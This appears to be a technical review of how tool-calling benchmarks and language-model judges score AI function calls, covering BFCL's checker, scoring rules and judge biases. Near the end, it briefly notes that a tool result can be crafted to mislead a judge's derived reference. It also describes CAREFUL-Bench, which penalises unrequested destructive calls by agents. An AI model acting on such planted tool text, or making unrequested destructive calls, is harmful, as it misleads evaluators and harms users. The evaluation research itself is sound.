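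### Averaging over calls

An evaluator can calculate a score for each call and take the mean, or add up the counts from all calls and calculate one score. Suppose one call has one argument, which is right, and another has ten, five of which are right. The mean of the two scores is (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. Adding up the counts gives 6/11, or about 0.55.

Averaging per-call scores gives every call equal weight, while pooling gives every argument equal weight, so a few very large calls can make a benchmark look harder under pooling. Researchers often call the per-call average "macro" and the pooled score "micro", but the labels are easy to mix up. *Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models* (2026) first describes micro as the per-item score, then a few sentences later defines it as the pooled one. The paper reports both scores for whole calls and for individual arguments,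 where an argument counts only if its name and value both match.

WAPIIBench also seems to report both kinds of recall under different names. Its "mean argument recall" is an average over tasks. Its share of "correct argument names" looks pooled, since that share and the share of missing arguments add up to 1 for every model. For Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, when the model also had to choose the operation, the average over all tasks was 0.33 and the apparently pooled figure was 0.29. Even that small difference could easily change the order of two closely matched models.

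### Calls with no arguments

Some correct calls have no arguments, such as a call that lists all of a user's calendars. If the model also writes none, precision and recall are both 0/0, and the evaluator has to score the call as 1, score it as 0 or leave it out of the average. Suppose a test has ten calls, and in two of them neither the correct call nor the model's call has arguments. If the other eight have a mean score of 0.75, the overall mean is 0.80 when the two calls are scored as 1, 0.60 when they are scored as 0 and 0.75 when they are left out.

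This is a practical concern for WAPIIBench's smaller set of tasks, which Maninger and colleagues took from real code. In several of them, the operation needs no arguments beyond those already in the web address, so a model given the address only has to close the parenthesis without adding arguments.

Two papers that score other parts of tool use handle the same division by zero in opposite ways. *ARCHER* (2026) measures precision and recall over calls to a calculator and sets the denominator to at least 1, so both scores are 0 when the reference requires no calls and the model makes none. *ToolLIFT* (2026) measures F1 over the links between calls, where one call uses another's output, and sets it to 1 when neither plan has any links. A score of 1 makes more sense when leaving something out was correct, though it can raise the average considerably if such cases are common.

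Sometimes only one side is empty. If the reference has four arguments and the model writes none, recall is 0 but precision is still undefined. F1 can still be computed as 2m / (g + r), which gives 0, and the Jaccard index is also 0. Pooling mostly avoids the issue because an empty call adds nothing to either count, but a model then gets no credit for correctly writing no arguments.

### Outputs that cannot be parsed

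A model may produce broken JSON or code that fails to run, leaving the scorer with no arguments to compare. WAPIIBench reports most scores twice, once over all tasks and once over only the tasks where the model's code was executable. Maninger et al. (2025) justify this with a hypothetical model that always picks the right operation but makes a syntax error in the arguments half the time. Measured over all tasks, it would seem to pick the right operation only 50% of the time.

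Qwen2.5-Coder 32B comes close to that hypothetical case in the 2026 results. When it had to choose both the operation and the arguments, only 43% of its programs were executable.

| Score for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Over all 395 tasks | Over executable programs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean precision | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Mean recall | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Mean Jaccard index | 0.30 | 0.71 |

Recall is consistent with scoring each failed program as 0, since 0.76 × 0.43 is about 0.33. Precision does not change, although it would have been about 0.35 over all tasks if each failed program had counted as 0. The two precision figures are also identical for every other model in the table, so the mean probably excludes tasks where precision is undefined.

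Under that rule, the figures in the "all tasks" column are not all computed over the same programs. The precision of 0.81 comes from about 170 programs, while the recall of 0.33 comes from all 395 tasks. Combining them would give an F1 of 0.47, but counting failures as 0 in both would give an F1 of about 0.34.

The 2025 paper appears to use a different rule, which counts unusable outputs as 0. DeepSeek-Coder 7B produced executable code for 57% of tasks, and its precision was 0.63 over those programs and 0.36 over all tasks. Scoring the remaining tasks as 0 would give the same overall figure, since 0.63 × 0.57 is about 0.36.

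The change seems to affect executable programs as well. Between the 2025 and 2026 papers, Code Llama 7B's recall over executable code went from 0.41 to 0.40 and its Jaccard index from 0.37 to 0.36, but its precision rose from 0.57 to 0.71. The researchers also adjusted the prompt and the evaluation pipeline, so the comparison is not exact. Still, the simplest explanation is that the model often wrote no arguments, and that those programs counted as 0 in the 2025 precision average and were left out of the 2026 one. A reader comparing only the precision figures could mistake the rise for a real improvement.

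Published descriptions of the denominator are not always reliable either. Kavathekar and colleagues write that they compute all their other scores only on valid JSON outputs. In one test on a device with a smartphone processor, 40% of DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B's outputs were valid, and its Argument Completeness Score was 0.387. No score in that set of results is higher than the share of valid outputs. This would be unlikely if invalid outputs were excluded, so each one probably counted as 0. In that case, the score over valid outputs alone would be about 0.97, which would mean the model was good at naming arguments but bad at producing valid JSON.

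Scores over all outputs are better for choosing a model to deploy, since a call that cannot run is useless. Scores over valid outputs help locate faults, but they can be unfair to a model that formats its output reliably, because each model is judged on a different set of tasks. The tasks on which a weaker model produced valid code may have been easier.

### Precision and recall of whole calls

Many papers report precision and recall without measuring arguments. *Tool Calling for Arabic LLMs* (Ersoy, Altinisik and colleagues, 2025), for example, applies both scores only to the name of the tool. It calculates them for each tool, counting "no call" as a tool, and then averages them, weighting each tool by how often it occurs in the test data. With those weights, recall equals the share of test cases in which the model chose the right tool.

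The researchers measure arguments with a separate exact-match score, which requires the tool name and all the values to be correct. For a model trained on English tool calls and tested on Arabic requests from the Glaive dataset, precision was 1.00, recall was 0.99 and the exact-match score was 0.69. Reading the precision and recall as argument scores would suggest that the model made almost no mistakes.

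*M³-Bench* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also counts whole calls, but uses a softer test of whether two calls match. It turns each call into text, uses a language model to represent the text as a list of numbers, and pairs the model's calls with reference calls to the same tool when their representations are similar enough. Precision is the share of the model's calls that are paired, and recall is the share of reference calls that are paired, both pooled over the whole benchmark. GPT-5 Mini had a recall of 0.48 and a precision of 0.24, so about three quarters of its calls had no match in the reference. This precision does not measure how many needless arguments the model wrote, and a paired call may still contain a wrong value. The benchmark reports the similarity of arguments separately.

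*PluginEval* uses an even larger unit, the whole request. Its recall is the share of tool-requiring requests that the model completes correctly, so a request that needs three calls counts as a failure if one of them has a wrong argument. This measure is closer to exact match than to the recall in the calendar table.

The rule for matching calls can change the result completely. *AuditKIT* (2026), a software package for evaluating models, offers three built-in rules:

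- "Exact" requires the same tool and the same arguments.
- "Subset" requires every reference argument but allows extra ones.
- "Name" checks only the tool.

The calendar call would have a precision and recall of 0 under "exact" and "subset", and of 1 under "name". If the model had written all four reference arguments correctly and added only `notify`, the call would also pass under "subset". The package adds the rule to the score's name whenever the user changes the default, so that scores based on different rules aren't averaged together.

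### Origins in slot filling

These measures are older than tool calling. Dialogue systems that book flights or restaurants have long turned sentences into sets of slots with values, a task known as slot filling. In "a flight from Boston to Denver on Monday", the slots are the origin, the destination and the day. Researchers commonly score slot filling with F1 over the slots. For longer conversations, they also use joint goal accuracy, which corresponds to exact match because it requires every slot to be correct at a given point.

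Abdelaziz, Basu and colleagues (2024) make the connection between slot filling and tool calling explicit in *Granite-Function Calling Model*, where they use "slot", "parameter" and "argument" interchangeably. They trained IBM's Granite model partly on older dialogue datasets converted into tool calls, including ATIS, a collection of air-travel requests. One of their training tasks is slot filling in JSON, in which the model receives a conversation and a list of parameters and must return every parameter whose value the conversation contains.

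A traditional slot-filling system chooses slot names from a fixed list, so it cannot invent one. Unless its output is restricted, a language model can write argument names that the tool does not define. Low precision in a tool call can therefore come from illegal arguments as well as unnecessary ones, and the score does not distinguish between them.

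## Deciding by rule whether a value is correct

Computing exact match or conditional value accuracy requires a rule for whether each value is correct. Testing for equality works for a duration of 30 minutes, but it fails for many other values. "NYC" and "New York" are the same city, and "14:00" and "2 pm" are the same time. A guest list means the same thing in any order. If the user asks for an email to a colleague, many different texts would be correct. A model can also write out a default such as `"notify": false` or omit it, with the same effect.

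Any rule for comparing values can reject correct ones or accept wrong ones. A more tolerant rule usually rejects fewer correct values but accepts more wrong ones. BFCL stays fairly strict, relying on lists of acceptable values and a small amount of text clean-up.

### How BFCL checks a call

BFCL's code is public, and Llama Stack, a Meta toolkit for building AI applications, includes an adapted copy of the checker in its port of BFCL V3. *Notation Matters* (2026), a comparison of formats for tool calls, reports that the current version, V4, still uses a syntax-tree matcher. The paper credits the matcher with giving the same result every time and avoiding the cost of a language-model judge.

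For the dentist appointment, a reference with its lists of acceptable values might look like this:

```json
{
  "create_event": {
    "title": ["Dentist appointment", "Dentist"],
    "start": ["2027-03-09T14:00"],
    "duration_minutes": [30],
    "location": ["Hill Street Clinic"]
  }
}
```

In the ported code, the check of a single call runs as follows:

1. The parser reads the model's output as a line of Python, such as `create_event(title="Dentist", ...)`, and extracts the tool's name and the arguments. Output that it cannot parse fails. The parser works out simple arithmetic, so `duration_minutes=15*2` counts as 30.
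2. The tool's name must match the reference.
3. Every parameter that the schema requires must be present.
4. Each argument's name must be in both the schema and the reference.
5. Each value must have the declared type. A whole number passes where the schema asks for a decimal, but not the reverse, so 30.0 fails as a whole number of minutes. So does "30" written as text.
6. Each value must match one of the acceptable values.
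7. If the model left out an argument that is in the reference, the list of acceptable values for that argument must include an empty string, which marks it as optional.

The checker takes the arguments one at a time, in the order the model wrote them, applies steps 4 to 6 to each, and stops at the first error.

Test authors can use the empty string to handle defaults. If the reference included `"notify": [false, ""]`, the checker would accept a call that sets `notify` to `false` or omits it, but would still reject `"notify": true`. Test authors have to anticipate each such case because the checker doesn't look up defaults in the schema.

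### What the text rule accepts and rejects

Before comparing two pieces of text, the checker converts both to lower case, deletes spaces and seven punctuation marks (comma, full stop, slash, hyphen, underscore, asterisk and caret), and turns single quotes into double ones. According to a comment in the code, this is so that a model doesn't lose credit for writing "April 1,2024" instead of "April 1, 2024". The constructed pairs below show how the rule works in other cases.

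| Acceptable value | Model's value | Same meaning? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | new york | yes | accepted |
| New York | NYC | yes | rejected |
| 14:00 | 2 pm | yes | rejected |
| ana_lee (a username) | analee | no | accepted |
| 1/12/2027 | 11/2/2027 | no | accepted |
| 1.5 (as text) | 15 | no | accepted |

A test author can prevent the wrongful rejections by adding "NYC" and "2 pm" to the lists. The wrongful acceptances are harder to fix because the reference cannot exclude a value. Removing the slashes makes the two dates identical, although in American notation one is 12 January and the other is 2 November.

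Deleting punctuation can also hide errors that matter in a real service. The people-search service that Li and colleagues tested ignored a company-size range written with a hyphen instead of a comma, but BFCL's rule would treat "11-50" and "11,50" as the same value.

Lists must match item by item, in order. A reordered guest list fails unless the reference includes that order too, and five guests can appear in 120 orders. For objects, the checker compares each field with its own list of acceptable values, but according to a comment in the code, this doesn't work for objects inside other objects. Free text such as an email body has too many acceptable versions to list, so the method suits it only when the request gives the exact wording.

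Some requests need several calls at once. The model must make the same number of calls as the reference, in any order. The checker goes through the reference calls and pairs each with the first of the model's calls that fits, without reconsidering earlier pairs. Suppose one reference call accepts room A or room B, and the next accepts only room A. If the model books A and then B, the checker pairs A with the first reference call, leaving only B for the second, and wrongly fails a correct answer.

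BFCL also has items for which no available tool is suitable, and the model passes these by not making a call. The ported code counts output it cannot parse as no call, so a model that tries to call an unsuitable tool but gets the syntax wrong still passes.

### The calendar call in the checker

Once in Python form, the model's call for the dentist appointment passes the first three steps, and its title also passes. The start time then becomes "20270309t15:00", which doesn't match "20270309t14:00", so the checker stops. If the model fixed each reported error and tried again, finding all four errors would take four attempts.

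| Version of the call | Error reported | Faults not yet reported |
|---|---|---|
| As written | invalid value for `start` | `notify`, `priority`, `location` |
| Start time corrected | unexpected parameter `notify` | `priority`, `location` |
| `notify` removed | unexpected parameter `priority` | `location` |
| `priority` removed | `location` not provided | none |

The call scores 0, the same as an empty reply or a call to the wrong tool. The error type gives more detail, but it is the same for `notify` and `priority`, so it doesn't distinguish unnecessary arguments from illegal ones.

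Counts of error types also depend on the order of the checks. The checker reports a missing optional argument only when it finds nothing else wrong, so a tally of its messages will understate how often models omit optional arguments. If the model had written `priority` before `start`, the tally would have recorded the same faults as an unexpected parameter instead of a wrong value.

### Valid calls that the checker rejected

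The checker is designed for BFCL's own data and can give very misleading scores on other data. Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Switchcraft* while building a router, a small model that sends each request to the cheapest language model likely to get the tool call right. They needed a label for every call to train the router, so scoring errors would have put wrong labels in the training data. They wrote a more tolerant checker and applied both it and the original to the same outputs from GPT-5.3-chat.

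| Dataset | Calls scored | Accuracy, BFCL's checker | Accuracy, Switchcraft's checker | Rejected only by BFCL's | Rejected only by Switchcraft's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, single-turn | 2,351 | 84.1% | 86.7% | 67 | 6 |
| Glaive | 83,814 | 44.0% | 88.5% | 37,277 | 2 |
| CONFETTI | 506 | 0.0% | 53.2% | 269 | 0 |
| xLAM-60K | 60,000 | 17.4% | 82.3% | 39,302 | 323 |
| Hermes | 8,940 | 59.7% | 86.5% | 2,531 | 139 |
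| All | 155,611 | 35.1% | 85.8% | 79,446 | 470 |

BFCL's checker rejected 79,446 calls that the new one accepted, about half of the total. Some of the rejected values were identical to the reference. In one example, a call to synchronize customer data contained an object with login details for two services. BFCL's table of types includes "dict" but not "object", the standard JSON Schema name for the same thing, so the checker crashed when it looked up the type, and it marked the call wrong. Adding "object" to the table would not fix this, because the checker also cannot compare the nested objects.

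A call to find the common elements of three lists failed for a different reason. BFCL wraps acceptable values in a list, and the checker treated the three lists as three alternative answers. The model's output correctly contained all three, so it could not match any single one. In a third case, the model listed a student's courses and grades correctly but in a different order from the reference.

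Other rejections came from defaults and formats. One reference set a page number to 0, the documented default, and the checker rejected a call that left it out. Another rejected call gave a date of birth without the final "Z" that marks a timestamp as universal time. Agarwal and colleagues write that BFCL does not normalize spaces or punctuation in text. Llama Stack's copy of the checker does, but the examples of mismatched text that Agarwal and colleagues give still fail under that code because it removes neither the "Z" nor the "th" in "15th June".

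The new checker ignores order when comparing simple lists and compares nested objects field by field. It reads default values from the schema's descriptions and standardizes timestamps. Each change can also let wrong values pass, such as a latitude and longitude in the wrong order.

The 79,446 rejections are therefore only as reliable as the new checker, which the researchers validated with unit tests, a manual review of random entries and a language-model judge. They are also weak evidence about BFCL's own rankings. On BFCL's data the two checkers differ by 2.6 percentage points, and a score of exactly zero on CONFETTI looks more like the result of incompatible formats than of strict checking of values. All the outputs came from one model, so the comparison doesn't show whether BFCL's errors affect some models more than others.

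### Corrections to the CONFETTI reference answers

No comparison rule is reliable if the reference answer is wrong. For *CONFETTI*, Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues (2025) had people write 109 conversations, playing both the user and the agent, which yielded 506 test items. Agarwal and colleagues found faults in 138 of these items (27%) and changed them. They corrected the reference answer in 71 items and clarified the conversation in 86, with 19 items needing both changes.

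The most common fault, in 21 of the 71 corrected reference answers, was a wrong value in a structured argument. In one, the user asked for the balance of a savings account, but the reference contained the checking account number. Another 14 references called the wrong function, and 7 had the wrong free text, such as the subject line "Secret Santa RSVP" for a user who had said "white elephant RSVP". The other 29 had invalid formats, wrong dates or times, or mistakes about what had already happened in the conversation. One of these gave the time of a 4:20 pm US Eastern appointment as 09:20 UTC instead of 20:20.

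Nearly all the clarifications added a missing year. A user might ask to fly on 25 December, while the reference required 25 December 2023. The conversation writers had worked from a set date that the conversations did not state. A model that chose a different year, or asked which year the user meant, would have lost credit.

To find these faults, Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5 flag suspected errors in each item and propose changes, which a person then accepted, declined or edited. Nobody reviewed the items GPT-5 considered correct, so some errors probably remain. The method may also favour models that interpret conversations the way GPT-5 does, and two of the eight models in the study, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, are closely related to GPT-5.

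### Comparing by similarity

With similarity scores, evaluators don't have to list every acceptable phrase. Alkhouli and colleagues score text arguments with AlignScore, a model that estimates how well two pieces of text agree, and require exact equality for everything else. This allows partial credit. When a task needs a chain of calls, they multiply the scores, so three calls that score 0.9 each give about 0.73.

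Agarwal and colleagues use similarity only as a fallback. Their checker first standardizes case, spacing, punctuation and timestamps. If the texts still differ and the reference contains a space, the checker uses DistilBERT, a small language model, to convert each text into a list of numbers. It accepts the value if the cosine similarity of the two lists is at least 0.85, where 1 means that the lists point in the same direction.

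Limiting the fallback to phrases prevents some serious mistakes. "Buy" and "Sell" are single words, so the checker can't accept one for the other just because they are related. But the limit also makes the checker reject "IL" when the reference contains only "Illinois", even though the researchers consider the two equivalent.

Longer texts can score as similar even when they differ in a detail that matters. If the calendar accepted start times as phrases, "9 March 2027 at 15:00" might well count as close enough to "9 March 2027 at 14:00". The same could happen with Hill Street Clinic and Mill Street Clinic. For an email body, a similarity check may accept a good paraphrase, but it may also accept a draft that leaves out "not". A higher threshold would reject more of these errors, but also more good paraphrases.

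Agarwal and colleagues also tried BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences that originated in machine translation, but abandoned it because wrong calls could score high and correct calls with cosmetic differences could score low. Any measure of overlap has the same weakness on the calendar call, whose wrong start time matches the correct one in 15 of 16 characters.

### Running the call and comparing results

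Another approach is to run the model's call and compare its result with the expected one. The die-rolling item in Inspect Evals comes from a BFCL category scored this way and specifies an exact match between results. The probability of five sixes in 20 rolls is about 0.0013. A model could get the same number by asking for the probability of 15 rolls that are not sixes, each with a probability of 0.4. Comparing arguments would reject this call because `k` and `p` both differ, but comparing results would accept it unless rounding changed the last digit.

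If a check compares only the results of calls, wrong arguments pass when they happen to produce the right result. A flight search for the wrong day returns the same empty list as one for the right day if neither day has any flights. Correct calls can also fail if the answer changes between runs, as with a share price. Llama Stack's copy of BFCL's code allows a difference of 0.2 for real-time results, which appears to mean 20%. A model could then ask for the wrong company's share price and pass if the two prices were close.

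The method also needs a working copy of every tool. Agarwal and colleagues ruled it out for most of their data, which covers thousands of tools, many of them private. They did use it for BFCL's multi-turn conversations, where the user makes several requests in succession, because BFCL simulates the file systems, messaging services and other tools involved.

For these conversations, the scorer compares the final state of the simulation with the state that the reference calls produce. Every result returned by the reference calls must also appear among the results the model received. As in *WorkBench*, a model can recover from a mistake. Depending on the model, 12% to 45% of successful turns included at least one failed call. But a model that finds the right information through a different tool can fail, because the expected result never appears.

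This rule can miss extra calls. *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026) points out that BFCL's multi-turn checker does not count calls beyond those in the reference. An unrequested action can therefore pass if it leaves the final state unchanged, for instance because a later call reverses it. In real use, a message may already have reached someone before the reversal.

To catch such cases, *CAREFUL-Bench* classes as destructive 24 of the 49 functions that change something, including those that overwrite files or contact other people. A conversation passes only if BFCL's checker accepts it and the model made no duplicate changes and no destructive calls beyond those requested. A stricter version also requires the user's confirmation before each destructive call.

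### Capturing the request without sending it

When a model writes a program instead of a bare tool call, an evaluator can run the program and intercept the request before it goes out. Maninger and colleagues do this in WAPIIBench and compare the captured request with a reference. Because the request never reaches the service, the method is safe for tools that charge money or email people, and it works even when the service is unavailable.

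Capturing the request removes differences that exist only in the code. One program might write the start time as text, and another might calculate it with a date library. If both produce "2027-03-09T14:00", their requests are identical.

The scorer still has to compare the values in the request, so the same problems with equality arise. "2027-03-09T14:00Z" and "2027-03-09T15:00+01:00" are the same moment written for different time zones, but exact comparison against one rejects the other. Exact comparison rarely accepts a wrong value, and when it does, the reference is usually wrong. It also doesn't check how the service would respond, so a request that matches an outdated reference passes even if the service would now refuse it.

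### BFCL's versions and scores

BFCL has grown well beyond matching arguments. The project's own history, reproduced in G-REPA's *Gorilla*, gives these dates:

| Version | Announced | Main addition |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | February 2024 | single-turn calls curated by experts |
| V2 | August 2024 | "live" items contributed by companies and users |
| V3 | September 2024 | multi-turn conversations scored by final state |
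| V4 | July 2025 | web search, memory and sensitivity to formats |

The current version of Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* is V4, and the page for its software package lists a release from March 2026. The software writes an overall score file and separate files for the live, non-live and multi-turn categories.

The overall score is a relatively weak measure of argument correctness. According to LLM Reference's *BFCL* (2026), a page on a site that tracks benchmarks, V4 gives 40% of the weight to the agentic tasks of web search and memory, and 30% to multi-turn conversations. Live items, non-live items and tests of whether a model avoids needless calls get 10% each. The live and non-live items, which compare arguments directly, make up a fifth of the total, so a gain of five points in both would raise the overall score by one point.

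An incomplete run can distort the overall score even more. According to Gorilla, the summary columns give a 0 to every category that hasn't been run. With those weights, a model that scored 90% on live and non-live items and wasn't run on the rest would score 18% overall.

Agarwal and colleagues report recent results by category from their own runs on a sample of BFCL V3 items. They scored the first two columns with their more tolerant checker and the third by final state, so the figures are not leaderboard scores.

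| Model | Non-live, single-turn (100 items) | Live, single-turn (139 items) | Multi-turn (150 turns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.0% | 77.7% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.3-chat | 96.0% | 79.1% | 62.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 93.0% | 76.3% | 60.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 89.0% | 63.3% | 68.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 86.0% | 73.4% | 39.3% |

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-chat score almost the same where the scorer compares arguments, differing by two items in the live category, but they are 15 points apart on multi-turn conversations. Kimi-K2.5 has the lowest live score in the table and the second-highest multi-turn score. In 2025, Patil and colleagues found a similar divide, with leading models doing well on single-turn calls but struggling with memory and long tasks.

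Part of the multi-turn gap may come from the test setup, which required a tool call in every reply. Most models therefore kept calling tools until they reached the limit of 21, and a needless call could undo a turn they had already solved. Kimi-K2.5's interface did not enforce the requirement, and the model nearly always stopped by itself.

The multi-turn figures are also more lenient than BFCL's own, because Agarwal and colleagues scored each turn separately and started it from the correct state, whereas BFCL requires a model to get every turn of a conversation right. If failures were independent, a model that passed 77% of turns would complete about 36% of four-turn conversations.

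## Language-model judges and audits of the scorers

Many evaluators use a language model as a judge because fixed rules handle free text and differently worded values poorly. A judge can also work without a reference call, which is useful for monitoring deployed agents because nobody writes reference calls for live requests.

### What a judge sees and returns

Microsoft's *Agent evaluators*, a documentation page for its Foundry platform, describes a judge called Tool Input Accuracy. The judge receives the user's query, the agent's response with its tool calls, and the tool definitions. It returns pass or fail with a reason. To pass, a call must include every required parameter and no unexpected ones, and each value must be supported by the conversation and have the right type, the right format and appropriate content. The dentist call should fail because of its start time, `notify` and `priority`.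 The judge might not flag the missing clinic, because `location` is optional in the schema.

The judge in Strands Agents' *Tool Parameter Accuracy Evaluator* only checks whether the values in each call can be traced to the conversation history, and answers yes or no. The documentation warns that the judge sometimes marks valid parameters as inaccurate, and advises developers to check that the history is complete. It also warns that verdicts on the same case can differ between runs.

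*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on calls for 3,808 synthetic workplace tasks. Each judge saw the query, the tool schemas and the model's calls, and in half of the tests it also saw the reference. It scored the choice of tools, argument structure, order of calls and coverage of the request as 0, 0.5 or 1, with a one-sentence reason for each score. The researchers compared these scores with those of a fixed program, on a scale where a judge whose scores were unrelated to the program's would average about 50%.

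When judges scored the hardest queries without seeing a reference, agreement ranged from 69% to 85% and depended more on which model had written the calls than on the judge. For any one model's calls, agreement rates for the six judges, which ranged from a small open model to GPT-5.4, were within about four points of each other. Showing the reference raised agreement for some judges but lowered it by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Verma and colleagues think these two judges followed the reference's order of calls too strictly.

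The results provide little evidence about argument values, because the fixed program compares only argument names. Even for names, a human annotator agreed with the program on only 82.5% of 120 checked records. The annotator often accepted extra arguments that the schema permits but the program penalizes, so some of the judges' apparent mistakes may be reasonable verdicts.

### Correct values that judges reject

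*Judges Follow the Reference* tests judges on one argument value at a time. The judge receives the request, the most recent tool calls and their results, a description of the parameter, and a proposed value. It then estimates the probability that the value is correct.

The researchers sort values into five "derivation paths" by how directly the judge could verify them. A text-matching program assigns each value to the first path that fits.

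| Path | Where the value comes from | Calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | the part of the dialogue that the judge sees | "Hill Street Clinic", which the user typed |
| History-only | earlier text missing from the judge's input | an event's identifier, deep in a long search result |
| Format | the history, but written differently | "2027-03-09" for "9 March 2027" |
| Default | a default in the schema | `notify` set to `false`, if the schema gives that default |
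| No source | no match under the other rules | a start time worked out from "an hour after my last meeting" |

The test data come from three collections. FC-RewardBench has single requests, each with a correct call and a wrong one from a real model. *ComplexFuncBench* (2025) has tasks with several steps and long tool results, and FinTrace has financial queries. Five of the seven judges are open language models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. The other two, CLM and Jev, are scoring models that return a probability instead of text.

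Judges use the probability scale very differently, so the researchers set a separate threshold for each judge and dataset, chosen so that the judge accepted 80% of correct values overall. In *ComplexFuncBench*, this threshold was 0.002 for one judge and 0.631 for another. The derivation gap of a path is the judge's acceptance rate for correct visible values minus its acceptance rate for correct values on that path.

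| Dataset | Path | Derivation gap across the seven judges |
|---|---|---|
| FC-RewardBench | default | 14 to 51 points |
| *ComplexFuncBench* | history-only | 56 to 81 points |
| FinTrace | no source | 23 to 32 points |

The gap remained even in the largest of the open models, Qwen3.8-27B, which accepted 87% of the correct visible values in FC-RewardBench but only 51% of the correct defaults.

In one *ComplexFuncBench* task, a user wanted to rent a car at Perth Airport and return it in Brisbane. The agent searched for cars, then correctly requested the details of vehicle 657356933. That ID first appeared 2,946 characters into the search result, but the judges' input included only the first 1,000 characters. All four judges in the example rejected the request. The researchers shortened the results deliberately because deployed agents often trim old tool outputs to save space.

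In FC-RewardBench and *ComplexFuncBench*, values the judge could not see were correct about as often as visible ones, so their accuracy does not justify distrusting them. In FC-RewardBench, 77% of default values were correct, compared with 75% of visible ones, and in *ComplexFuncBench* the figures were 83% for history-only values and 82% for visible ones. In FinTrace, however, only 45% of values with no source were correct, compared with 97.5% of visible ones, so some of the distrust there is justified.

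The gap matters most when a system blocks a call because one argument scores low. In 20 of 21 combinations of judge and dataset, among correct calls with both visible and out-of-view values, the judge gave its lowest score to an out-of-view value more often than expected by chance.

### Missing information and misleading references

A judge may reject a correct value because it lacks the necessary information, or because nothing in its input states what the value should be. The researchers tested both explanations with four of the judges. They report most results as AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a random correct value above a random wrong one (50% is chance).

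The first test moved one value in each of 257 requests from the user's message into the result of an earlier tool call, where it was one of eight entries. When the judge could see the correct entry, AUROC was between 92% and 99.9%. When the correct entry came after the cutoff and a wrong one stayed visible, AUROC fell to between 40% and 49%. All four judges tended to rank the visible wrong value above the hidden correct one, so they had not simply become unsure. Three of them could read the full history, and with it their AUROC rose to at least 98%.

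Restoring the history also helped on real *ComplexFuncBench* tasks, where it narrowed the gap for history-only values by 38 to 63 points. It didn't improve AUROC for values with no source in the text, and lowered it by 14 points for Qwen3-8B.

Default values can cause scoring errors even when no argument is missing from the call. In one FC-RewardBench item, the user asks about Adriel's internships without naming an organization, so the correct value for the organization is the schema's default, "Not specified". All four judges scored the correct call below their thresholds, even after the researchers added a line restating the default. They accepted it when the input explained that the default applied because the request named no organization.

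Across 142 defaults, restating the default changed acceptance by at most 6 points, while an explanation of this kind raised it to 73–88%. The researchers selected those 142 because the explanation said the default applied. Across all 185 correct defaults, acceptance still rose from 51–66% to 73–86%.

Judges also follow a reference that is wrong. When a user asked for an alarm at "5 in the afternoon", a note with the correct value led all four judges to accept 17:00 and reject 15:00. When the researchers changed only the time in the note to 15:00, all four reversed both verdicts, although the note still quoted the user's words. Such complete reversals were rare, but wrong references had large effects overall. In FC-RewardBench and *ComplexFuncBench*, they lowered acceptance of correct values by 15 to 57 points and raised acceptance of wrong values by 20 to 58 points. In FinTrace, where the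 researchers had used rules to generate the wrong values, acceptance of wrong values rose by at most 20 points, but acceptance of correct values fell by 26 to 73 points for three of the four judges.

Verma and colleagues found a different pattern when they swapped in the reference from another task. On hard queries, Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement with the fixed program was 78.9% with either the right or the wrong reference. Agreement would probably have been much lower if the model had followed the wrong reference. A reference about an unrelated task may be easier for a judge to disregard than one with a single wrong value.

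### Writing a reference before judging

The remedy that *Judges Follow the Reference* proposes is called DEREF, for "derived reference". It works in two steps:

1. A separate model reads the full history and the tool's schema, but not the proposed value. It writes what each argument's value should be and where that value comes from, or states that the history does not determine it.
2. The judge receives this text along with its usual shortened input, then scores the proposed value.

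DEREF improved AUROC for all four judges on all three datasets.

| Judge | FC-RewardBench | *ComplexFuncBench* | FinTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLM | 72.5% → 89.6% | 63.4% → 85.6% | 83.4% → 89.1% |
| Jev | 90.8% → 93.3% | 75.0% → 88.7% | 89.1% → 93.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.8% → 89.5% | 66.8% → 83.1% | 85.2% → 92.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 92.0% → 93.4% | 78.9% → 95.1% | 89.3% → 92.3% |

In the test with the hidden source, the method raised every judge to at least 98%. It also beat RevisEval, the strongest earlier method, which gives the judge a corrected version of the proposed call. It did so in 10 of the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, 8 of them significantly.

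Access to the full history explains only part of the gain. Qwen3.8-27B had an AUROC of 85.5% on *ComplexFuncBench* when it judged from the full history, 90.3% when it also reasoned before answering, and 96.0% with the full history and a derived reference but no reasoning. Hiding the proposed value from the model that writes the reference reduced the share of wrong values it endorsed in *ComplexFuncBench* from 6.6% to 1.1%. Hiding the value also lowered the average AUROC on that dataset, but raised it on the other two.

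For three of the four judges, DEREF did not narrow the gap for values with no source in FinTrace. A wrong reference can lead to a wrong judgment, and a tool result can be deliberately written to make the model derive a wrong reference. Writing one reference took 2 to 7 seconds on a GPU, while the largest judge took about a tenth of a second per value. The study did not test leading general-purpose models as judges, and these may be better at working out values on their own.

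### PluginEval's judge and error categories

*PluginEval* gives its judge, GPT-5.2, a human-verified reference. The benchmark has 3,000 items in Chinese, of which 2,500 need tool calls and 500 are designed to elicit an unnecessary one. The judge first matches tools by exact name, then sets aside pairs where either call has no arguments. For the remaining pairs, it decides whether the arguments mean the same thing and gives a short reason. It may use the query to interpret a value but not to add requirements to the reference. It accepts aliases and different number formats but is strict about time, so a date range does not match a single date.

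A request counts as correct only if the model calls every required tool with correct arguments. Each failure is counted once, as a missed tool, a parameter error or, for the 500 tempting items, a needless call. The table adds a column, calculated from the published figures, for parameter errors among requests where the model missed no tool.

| Model | Correct | Missed tool | Parameter error | Parameter error if no tool missed | Needless call |
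|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.6% | 14.0% | 18.5% | 21.4% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.0% | 17.7% | 17.4% | 21.1% | 18.6% |
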